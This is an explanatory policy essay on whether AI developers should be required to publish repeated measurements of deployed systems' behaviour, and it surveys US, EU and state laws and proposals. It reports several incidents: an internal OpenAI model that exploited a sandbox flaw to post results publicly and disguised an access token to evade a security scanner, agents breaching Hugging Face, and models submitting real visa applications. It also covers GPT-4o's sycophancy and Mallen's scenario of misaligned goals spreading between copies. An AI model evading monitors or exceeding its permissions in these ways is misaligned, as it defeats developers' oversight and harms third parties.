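# Public reporting of how deployed AI systems behave over time: the case for and against making it mandatory

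## What it means to track a deployed AI system's alignment over time

AI companies usually publish safety results when they release a model. The product keeps changing afterwards, but they publish much less about how it behaves in the following months. Several proposals would require them to measure that behaviour repeatedly and publish the figures.

### Why behaviour changes after release

A chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT runs on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more text. The model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The developer of a commercial chatbot adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation), filters that block some requests and replies, and tools such as web search. Some products also have a router that sends easy questions to a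 cheaper model and hard ones to a stronger model. The deployed system is the combination of all these parts that users interact with.

Any of these parts can change while the product keeps its name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to its model GPT-4o in the year after launch, each with new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model answers. System prompts are even easier to change because they are only text. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told the fact-checkers at PolitiFact that one sentence in a prompt can fundamentally alter how a chatbot responds. A new routing rule changes which model answers a question, even if the models themselves stay the same. New tools matter too. Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI added an appendix to its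 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as writing replies.

A system's behaviour can also change without any change to its software. People find new uses for it. OpenAI said in 2025 that many users had come to rely on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. Conversations also get longer, and some faults appear only late in a long exchange. Even the same input can produce different outputs by chance. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a US government report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, gives this variability as one reason why testing before release cannot be enough. Another is that such testing mostly takes place in controlled settings, which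 cannot reproduce the variety of real use.

### Measurements, trajectories and system cards

An AI system is aligned if it behaves as intended. Some developers publish a model spec, which describes how their models should behave. An alignment-relevant measurement describes how a system does behave, such as the share of replies that contradict the evidence to flatter a user, or the share of tasks in which an agent exceeds its permissions. A score on a mathematics exam measures capability, which is what the system can do. Capability and alignment can be closely related. For example, skill at finding security flaws is a capability, but it is an alignment failure if an agent uses that skill on a computer it has no permission to enter.

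A trajectory is a series of alignment-relevant measurements of the same system or product line, taken over time. (Engineers also use the word for the sequence of steps an agent takes within a single task, which is a different thing.)

Most published safety figures come instead from system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and safeguards at the time of release. OpenAI says in the GPT-6 Astra card that values published at launch reflect the versions tested at the time. The company runs its main tests of harmful replies on the model without the surrounding safeguards, so the scores describe only one component of the deployed system. It also warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with the new ones, because its policies, graders and test data keep changing. Comparing several cards therefore does not show how behavior has changed over time.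 The card has a change log, but the entries are mostly clarifications, corrections and notes on new products.

Some system cards do include results for a short series of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports how four successive models scored on the same set of difficult prompts. The scores below are the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's content policy.

| Subject of the prompts | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 | Version 5.3 | Version 5.5 |
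|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Non-violent illegal acts | 0.907 | 0.947 | 0.927 | 0.957 |

In the row for sexual content, the latest score of 0.806 means little alone, but after 0.940 and 0.857 it looks like a decline over two releases. OpenAI found the latest drop statistically significant, as it did for gore, and noted that a further safeguard outside the model is meant to keep graphic erotic content from users. The model and the deployed system can therefore change in different directions. OpenAI also built the prompts around cases that its models were handling badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary use, and the table covers only four releases, not any changes between them.

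OpenAI has also tried to publish safety results more continuously. According to Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content*, the company opened a Safety Evaluations Hub and promised to update it periodically, because system cards give results only at launch.

### Three kinds of report

In debates about "transparency reports", people often fail to distinguish three kinds of document. A series of behaviour measurements reports the same metric at intervals, so readers can see whether it is rising or falling. A risk report is a developer's periodic written argument about how much risk its models pose. It may cite measurements, but its conclusion is a judgement, which can stay the same from one report to the next even if the models' behaviour has changed. An incident report describes a single harmful or dangerous event.

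Incident reports cannot replace a series of measurements over time. Incident counts have no denominator, so a doubling may mean that the system got worse, that twice as many people used it, or that more people knew where to complain. Rao and colleagues also found that "AI incident" lacks a clear definition and that each public database applies its own criteria. One participant in their workshops complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on what the news covers.

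### What release-day documents missed

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI trains its models partly by rewarding answers that score well on several signals, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

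OpenAI's ChatGPT update had done well in tests before launch and in a trial with a small number of users. A few expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, without announcing it in advance. The company had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its Model Spec discourages the behaviour. It watched early usage and user feedback over the following weekend, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reported that widespread public complaints preceded the rollback.

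A published series based on the tests OpenAI was then running would not have shown GPT-4o's increased sycophancy, since those results looked good. A sycophancy score for every update, compared with earlier versions of GPT-4o, probably would have. The scores would have had to be listed by update rather than by model name, because the name never changed. A quarterly publication would have reached the public long after users had noticed the problem themselves. It would still have been useful, because it would have forced the company to run the test before launch and later let outsiders check whether the repair had held.

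Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed code upstream of the bot. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the change let an outdated instruction into the system prompt, which made Grok mirror the tone of the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. The prompt also included an instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect statements. Grok made antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Anybody reading X could see the failure, and xAI paused the bot's replies the next evening, Engadget reported. The faulty version had been live for 16 hours, and xAI said the underlying model was not the cause, according to JNS's *xAI apologizes after Grok posts antisemitic, violent content*.

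If that account is right, tests of the model alone would have found nothing. Tests of the whole system might have found the problem if someone had run them after the prompt changed and had included hostile threads for Grok to imitate. A quarterly average over real use would have hidden the episode, because sixteen hours is only about 0.7% of a 90-day quarter. If traffic was even and one reply in ten (an invented figure) was unacceptable during those hours, the quarterly rate of unacceptable replies would have risen by only about seven in 10,000. Daily figures, or a figure for the worst day, would have shown the spike clearly.

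xAI's remedy was a different kind of disclosure. It promised to publish Grok's system prompt, and Willison (2025) could link to the exact lines when the company edited the prompts again a week later. That gives outsiders a record of what the developer changed. They still have to find out how the behaviour changed.

**OpenAI's long-running model, 2026.** The third case involves a model that never reached the public as a product. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use. Earlier models had stopped when they hit the limits of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which they run code, but this one often kept trying. During one evaluation, it was told to post its results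 only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. It followed the benchmark's own instructions instead, spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox, and posted the results to a public page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. In another case, a security scanner blocked it from using an access token, so it split the token into two pieces, disguised them and put them back together at runtime.

OpenAI discovered this behaviour through monitored use, after its existing tests had missed it. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored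 limited access, several weeks before the announcement. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covered a separate and more serious incident, which OpenAI disclosed the day after that announcement.

A published series would have missed all of this if it had covered only public products or repeated the old tests. A count of monitor alerts per thousand internal tasks could have shown it, but whether such a count belongs in post-deployment reporting depends on how deployment is defined. Rao and colleagues start the post-deployment period when a system enters "at least partial working operation", which plausibly covers staff use. OpenAI's account gave examples but no rates, though the company can evidently compare models this way. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it found that GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious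 misaligned behaviour as its predecessor.

### Misalignment that spreads during deployment

In all three cases, a developer changed something or deployed a new model. In the 2026 Redwood Research post *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that a system could also go wrong during use after passing an honest test at the start.

Mallen argues that a model may behave well in almost every situation and adopt a harmful goal only in a few, such as when someone gives it an unusually ambitious real-world task. Testers are unlikely to meet those situations before release. Once the model is deployed, many copies run at once, and a copy with an ambitious long-term goal has a reason to recruit others to it. It could leave traces in shared code or on the internet, alter memory files and system prompts, or tamper with the servers that run the model. Other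 copies might also pick up bad behaviour from shared material without any copy planning it. Mallen worries that this could end in "consistent adversarial misalignment", in which the copies reliably work against their developer. He thinks this could arise at lower levels of capability than the more familiar scenario, in which a model hides its aims throughout training and testing, because here the model may have no harmful aims to hide until it is deployed.

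Mallen calls this the most plausible near-term route to that outcome. He still considers it quite unlikely with the models of the time, which were too unreliable and too poor at stealth and long-term planning, but he expects those limits to disappear soon. Of the company documents he examined, only Anthropic's risk report on its Claude Mythos model discussed the danger, and he noted that the report's overall conclusion did not refer to that discussion.

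One reply is that if earlier deployments showed no spread, the next, slightly more capable one probably won't either. Mallen grants this some force but points out that growing capability is what would make spread possible. He also cites Grok as a case where a trait had already spread, but by xAI's account a faulty instruction triggered the behaviour. The episode therefore shows that a chatbot can absorb a style from public posts, which is weaker evidence than copies passing on a goal would be. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later provided better evidence. It listed agents adopting goals from one another among the causes of that breach, although this happened in internal tests under reduced safeguards.

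Researchers have started placing models in the middle of tasks that have already gone wrong and recording whether they carry on, ignore the problem or correct it. Preliminary results in *Towards deployment-time misalignment continuation evals*, by a research fellow working with the UK's AI Security Institute, suggest that leading models sometimes carry on. These results are harder to trust because models can sometimes detect that someone else wrote their supposed history. According to the same post, misalignment would have to spread through files, messages and memories that a developer could monitor, though monitoring all of them would be expensive and might invade users' privacy.

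If Mallen is right, repeating the release tests on a fresh copy of the model would not be enough, no matter how often the developer did it. That copy would lack the memories, shared files and messages through which the problem had spread, so later measurements would have to include them.

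## What the law already requires and what the proposals would add

None of the main AI laws in the United States or the European Union requires developers to publish regular measurements of how their deployed systems behave. Developers must publish certain documents when they release a model. Between releases, they must report serious incidents to governments and submit some confidential filings. A California law on companion chatbots comes closest to regular public measurement because it requires an annual count. Most newer proposals would extend incident reporting, and only a few would produce figures that could have shown GPT-4o becoming more sycophantic.

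### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. As Singer, Bateman and colleagues explain in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing the law, companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law leaves them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and gives public bodies the means to check.

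Developers' public reporting duties arise mainly at release. According to a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement. SB 53 therefore makes an existing industry practice mandatory without fixing its main weakness, which is that the figures describe the system on the day of its release.

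Developers have considerable say in which later changes require a new report. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has changed enough to require one. Whether an update like the April 2025 one to GPT-4o would count today depends heavily on OpenAI's own criteria. The change that set off Grok's antisemitic posts would be even harder to count, because according to xAI the underlying model had not changed.

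The subject matter of SB 53 is also narrow. The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evading control is an alignment failure, but so is flattering a distressed user, and SB 53 does not require anyone to report on that.

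SB 53's periodic reporting duty covers models used inside the company. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets and communicates in writing, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to the portal where companies file these summaries confidentially. OpenAI's long-running model counts as internal use because only staff could use it, and SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. The summaries are short risk reports, in the terms used earlier. They need not include measurements that can be compared from one quarter to the next, and the public does not receive them.

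Developers must also report any "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The statute exempts both the incident reports and the internal-use summaries from California's public records law (enacted text, Counsel Stack legal database). From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Readers will learn something about the industry from it but won't be able to follow one company's product from year to year.

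### How legislators narrowed SB 53

Earlier drafts would have made more information public. The committee's July 2025 analysis describes a version under which large developers would have posted on their websites, on a schedule they set themselves, their assessments of risk from internal use. By September, legislators had dropped public access to these assessments and tightened several of the incident categories.

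| Provision | July 2025 version | September 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Developer publishes them | Developer sends confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights | Always an incident | An incident only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control of a model | An incident if it causes death, bodily injury or damage to money or property rights | An incident only if it causes death or bodily injury |
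| Model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Always an incident | An incident only if it also demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |

The committee attributed the narrowing to opponents' concerns. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed it unless it was amended. Anthropic supported it. The amendments also dropped annual independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. A few amendments made the bill stricter. They lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to 50 and added the 24-hour deadline for imminent danger.

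Moving the internal-use assessments out of public view fits poorly with the bill's origins. SB 53 followed SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, objecting to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Published assessments would not strictly have shown a trajectory, because the July draft did not require the same metric each time, but they would have given outsiders regular information about how models were behaving between releases.

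### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had bypassed internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. In this incident, mentioned earlier, the agents had adopted goals from one another during internal tests. California officials said the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara.

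The definitions explain the officials' position. An agent had broken into another company's systems, which most people would call a loss of control, but nobody is known to have died or been injured, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The category for models that deceive their developers covers only behaviour that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and it excludes deception in tests designed to elicit it.

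The July 2025 draft might well have covered the breach, since loss of control then counted if it caused damage to money or property rights, though it is not certain that the cost of cleaning up after an intrusion is damage of that kind. The public knows about the breach because OpenAI announced it. Had the draft required a report, OpenAI would have filed it with the state, and the public would have been guaranteed only the anonymised annual summary.

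Kara finds the same pattern in other recent cases. Several jurisdictions already had reporting rules, but the public learned of these cases from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators. The fifteen-day reporting period is reasonable, but it never started to run, so anyone drafting a requirement should care more about how it defines an incident than about the deadline.

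### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. Developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report any safety incident to the state within 72 hours of determining that it occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers and publish annual reports.

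Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026. The law firm alert *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) describes it as closely mirroring the other two. All three laws aim at catastrophic risks and require developers to publish information about their safety protocols and report critical incidents to the state. According to the accounting firm KPMG, Illinois makes one important addition by requiring an independent third party to audit each large frontier developer's compliance every year.

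An annual audit of this kind checks whether a developer met its obligations, so repeated audits don't necessarily show how a system's behavior changes over time. A company could pass three audits in a row while its chatbot became steadily more likely to deceive people, provided it had carried out the assessments it promised.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* argues that the three statutes look intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency rules, New York an oversight office and Illinois audits. They share a scope, definitions and core obligations, and the centre expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere instead of running a separate system for each state. None of the three statutes requires developers to publish behaviour measurements. If the centre is right, it would be practical for one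 large state to add that duty, because companies would probably produce the figures for the whole country.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. Providers can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signatories send the Commission's AI Office a model report covering the risks they assessed, their evaluations and their safeguards. The report must also describe how the model is meant to behave, so the AI Office receives model specs that the public may never see.

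After release, a signatory generally updates the report for its most capable models on the market at least every six months, and sooner if it has grounds to think that its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. Exceptions include when nothing relevant has changed or when a more capable model will follow within a month. This schedule is more demanding than any that the state laws set for deployed models. If the AI Office asked for the same behavioural tests in each update, it could track how each model's behaviour changes over time. However, the Code does not prescribe such a set of tests, and signatories publish only summaries, with sensitive material removed, and only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

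The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the kind of harm. A provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The provider then sends further reports until it has resolved the incident. These reports also go to the authorities, not the public.

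OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face breach, as Kara records, so the European rules worked better here than California's. Kara criticizes them for not requiring an independent investigation or making developers routinely share what they learn with one another. The rules are also unclear about what a company must report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared code, and has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The institute thinks uncertainty about the scope of the duty may be part of the reason.

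Another gap is ordinary misbehaviour. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* concludes that providers probably have no duty under the Code to document adherence to parts of a model spec that are unrelated to a systemic risk. For example, the Code lists a systemic risk related to manipulating users but does not list failing to follow the law, which a model spec may well forbid.

### California's count of crisis referrals

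California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain something like a relationship. Operators must have a protocol for conversations about suicide that includes referring users to a crisis service. From 1 July 2027, each operator must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many of these referrals it issued in the previous calendar year and what protocols it has for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. The office must post data from the reports on its website.

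In form, this reporting requirement is close to what advocates of public reporting over time want. It is mandatory and periodic, it covers a deployed system in real use, and the public can read the reports. The law also has no computing threshold, so it can cover small operators that SB 53 does not.

The referral count is hard to interpret. Suppose an operator reports 40,000 referrals one year and 60,000 the next, while its user base doubles. The count has risen by half, but referrals per user have fallen by a quarter. That fall could mean that fewer users were in distress, or that the chatbot was missing more of them. The count also leaves out conversations in which the chatbot should have given a referral but didn't, which are the failures a reader would most want to know about. Legislators could fix much of this by also asking operators for the number of active users and an estimate, from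 a checked sample, of the share of at-risk conversations that received a referral.

Laws on companion chatbots are spreading faster than laws on frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts two states that enacted companion-chatbot laws in 2025, California and New York, and fourteen more that enacted such laws or similar ones in 2026. Republicans held the governorship and legislature in eight of the fourteen, and Democrats held both in the other six. Not all of the laws copy California's annual count, but these laws may be the easiest place to introduce a better one.

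### The White House demand

No general federal law requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that may apply in particular cases. For example, a publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and every state has a law on breaches of personal data. But a company that discovers alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell anyone.

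In October 2026 the White House appeared to make incident reporting mandatory. Anthropic had told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load it found the real one. The Super Intelligence Force, President Trump's AI task force, responded that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that the process "is not optional". *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) includes the full statement and notes that it does not make clear what penalties or enforcement would follow.

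The task force held its first official meeting the next week. It assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The companies also have an accord with the White House, which Trump calls "morally binding", and six of them have agreed under it to hire outside auditors. In November the task force recommended that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure (Eastland, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, 2026). At the end of that month companies were still deciding how, when and what to report (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). The demand is best understood as political pressure, possibly considerable, on companies that also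 want the government's goodwill.

Three federal agencies have written better, broader definitions than California's, but their guidance is voluntary and creates no legal duty like California's. Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026) describes the guidance, which covers a "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and compromises the rules or security measures its operator had set. An incident counts whether or not it harms anyone outside the company. The guidance also defines a near miss and provides channels for reporting both. The Hugging Face breach seems to fit the definition of a control incident easily.

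Another of Anthropic's disclosures shows a weakness in deadlines that start when the developer discovers an incident. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the police complained of a delay of about two months. Under a rule like California's, most of that delay would not have been a breach, because it came before Anthropic discovered the incident. In practice, such a rule gives a company that monitors its systems badly more time than one that monitors them well. Regular measurements would help because a developer has to examine how its systems behave to produce them.

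### Proposals for regular public figures

Chan's proposal, written at GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, comes closest to a published record of how a system's behaviour changes over time. Chan wants developers to report regularly on how closely their models follow their model specs, and to include results from after deployment. The reports could be standalone documents published at fixed intervals, updates to the system card or a live dashboard.

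Under this scheme a developer would divide each intended behaviour into parts and report on each one. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, divides honesty into parts including not lying and expressing uncertainty. For every behaviour, the system card would give a test result or explain why there isn't one. Once the model was in use, the developer would grade its real outputs against the spec, probably with automated tools and in a way that protected users' privacy, and publish the results and the method. It would also describe significant violations, which part of the spec they concerned and what it did about them. This record would help readers judge whether a bad episode was isolated or part of a decline.

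Chan acknowledges several drawbacks. It may be unclear what 95% adherence means, or whether 98% is meaningfully better. A low score can reflect how hard a behaviour is to instil rather than a lack of effort. Two companies' figures may not be comparable even when the behaviours have the same name. Most troubling, specs could get worse, because a company that must publish its adherence has a reason to write vague promises or leave out ones that are hard to keep.

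Chan does not call for a law, and leaves open when governments should require such reports, if at all. A law based on the idea would face a problem, because only OpenAI and Anthropic had published model specs when Chan wrote. Legislators would have to either require every covered developer to publish a spec or choose a set of behaviours for all of them to report on. The second option seems safer for a first law, because a company could not improve its results by promising less.

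Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, made a narrower proposal that would be easier to draft. In a New York Times essay of October 2025, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, he asked for regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps quarterly. OpenAI had just announced that it had "mitigated" the mental-health problems of ChatGPT users and would allow erotic content for verified adults. The same month, it published statistics on how common suicidal thoughts and psychosis were among users. Adler objected that OpenAI had left out historical comparisons, so nobody could tell whether things had improved. He pointed out that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish regular reports on other kinds of safety data. He thought laws may be needed too, because competition pushes companies to cut corners.

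The figures OpenAI released describe its users, so they could change because different people are using ChatGPT. A useful quarterly report would also measure the system's behavior, such as how often it encouraged a delusion. Measuring this need not be expensive. Adler says that OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy before releasing the 2025 update with less than $10 worth of computing power.

For models at work inside AI companies, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, try to fill a gap in both SB 53 and the EU Code, neither of which specifies what information about internal use developers should disclose or make public. They propose questions in four areas:

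- **Capabilities:** how the internal models score on tests relevant to automating AI research, and how they differ from public models.
- **Usage:** which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** how the company monitors the models, whether it has tried to fool its own monitors, and how the models score on tests of misalignment.
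- **Governance:** who has access, which uses the company prohibits, and how it responds to worrying behaviour.

The public would get summaries or redacted answers, while regulators and trusted outsiders would see the details. Several of the answers would be informative if tracked over time. If the share of training changes that a human reviews fell from 80% to 30% in a year (again, invented figures), that would be worth knowing even if no incident had occurred. But Charnock and colleagues suggest a fixed interval only for capability scores, which developers would report at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. A legislator who borrowed this schedule would do well to apply it to the misalignment tests too.

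*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, also proposes confidential filings. Companies would disclose every quarter how far they have automated AI research, with extra disclosures after material changes. The public would receive an annual aggregate report.

### Proposals to widen incident reporting

Kara's brief makes seven recommendations, all of which respond to cases like the Hugging Face breach. Two would extend mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Under two others, governments would specify which data developers must preserve and require more reliable attribution of agents, so that a victim can find out whose agent broke in. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. To encourage early and frank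 reports, governments would pilot safe harbours, which protect a company from some legal consequences of what it reports. The last is that developers plan how to fix each failure, that someone check whether they did, and that the lessons be shared across the industry.

This would have brought the Hugging Face breach within a reporting duty. Near misses are also more common than disasters, so they offer more to learn from. But measurements would still be needed, because counts of near misses, like incident counts, lack a denominator, and a successful safe harbour would raise the count by encouraging more reports. If companies also had to report how many tasks their agents had performed, the state could at least calculate a rate.

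Merken and Scarcella mention a pending federal bill that resembles Kara's programme in one respect. It would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". It had not become law by December 2026.

### The bills in Congress and the fate of state law

The most comprehensive federal bill among these proposals is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced on 23 July 2026 with Democratic support. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists its main requirements as model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and "ongoing assessments", with duties that vary by the size of the developer. The assessments could show how a system's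 behavior changes over time if developers had to repeat the same tests and publish the results. According to the sponsors' summary, the assessments concern catastrophic risk, so they would probably not cover sycophancy and similar everyday failures.

In September 2026, Senators Chris Coons, Katie Britt, Brian Schatz and James Lankford, two Democrats and two Republicans, presented a transparency bill under which the Federal Trade Commission would enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies, as Gold reported in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (2026). The same senators had written to eight companies in December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Character.AI and xAI. Alabama Political Reporter's *Sen. Britt signs onto letters demanding improved transparency from AI companies* (2025) says that reports of chatbots encouraging self-harm among children prompted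 the letters. In the text Senator Britt's office released, the senators compared system cards to nutrition labels and said that companies must keep monitoring their models and "publicly disclose new developments". The letters therefore asked for information after release, on user safety as well as catastrophe, but did not ask companies to report a fixed metric at fixed intervals.

A third bill, the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094), dates from March 2026. None of the three had become law by December 2026.

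Congress could also remove existing duties by overriding state AI laws. Two attempts to do so had failed by April 2026, according to Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026). President Trump issued an executive order in December 2025 promising a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and the White House released its outline the following March. The administration named New York's RAISE Act among the state laws it objected to. Companies have asked for federal transparency rules so that they can follow one set of requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework*. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reads the draft FRONTIER Act as turning the states' common approach into a federal one and overriding other state law.

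A decent argument for national rules is that a single format would make companies' figures easier to compare. But if Congress required only release-day documents and incident reports and barred states from going further, no state could then try requiring companies to publish repeated measurements, and the first real experiment would have to wait for another act of Congress. A federal law could avoid this by setting a minimum that states may exceed, or by exempting state rules on repeated measurements from the ban. Even then, constitutional limits on compelled disclosure would apply to what states could require.

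SB 53 already has a gentler way to reconcile state and federal rules. California's Office of Emergency Services can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer may then choose to follow the federal standard, and if it fails to meet that standard, it violates California law. Because guidance documents qualify, the state could in principle give legal force to voluntary federal standards, but only for companies that opt in. A law on behaviour measurements could work the same way, applying the state's own metrics until equivalent federal ones existed.

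The table shows where each measure stood in December 2026, and whether it would put repeated measurements of behaviour before the public.

| Law or proposal | Status | What recurs | Repeated behaviour measurements in public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Confidential summaries on internal use, normally quarterly; anonymised state report on incidents, annually from 2027 | No |
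| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Annual reports by the oversight office | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Annual compliance audit | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to compliance with a binding law | Model reports to the AI Office, generally every six months | No, only limited summaries |
| California SB 243 | In force; first reports due from July 2027 | Annual count of crisis referrals | Nearly, but without a denominator or a count of failures |
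| White House demand | Issued October 2026, with no stated penalties | Nothing on a fixed schedule | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Ongoing assessments of catastrophic risk | Only if developers must repeat the same tests and publish them |
| Coons-Britt-Schatz-Lankford bill | Bill | Disclosures that the Federal Trade Commission would enforce | Depends on what companies must disclose after release |
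| Chan | Proposal to developers | Results on adherence to the model spec | Yes |
| Adler | Proposal to developers, perhaps backed by law | Quarterly mental-health reports | Yes, on one subject |
| Kara | Proposal to governments | Nothing on a fixed schedule; more incidents and near misses to report | No |
| Charnock and colleagues | Proposal to developers | Capability scores at least every 90 days | Partly, in summary form |
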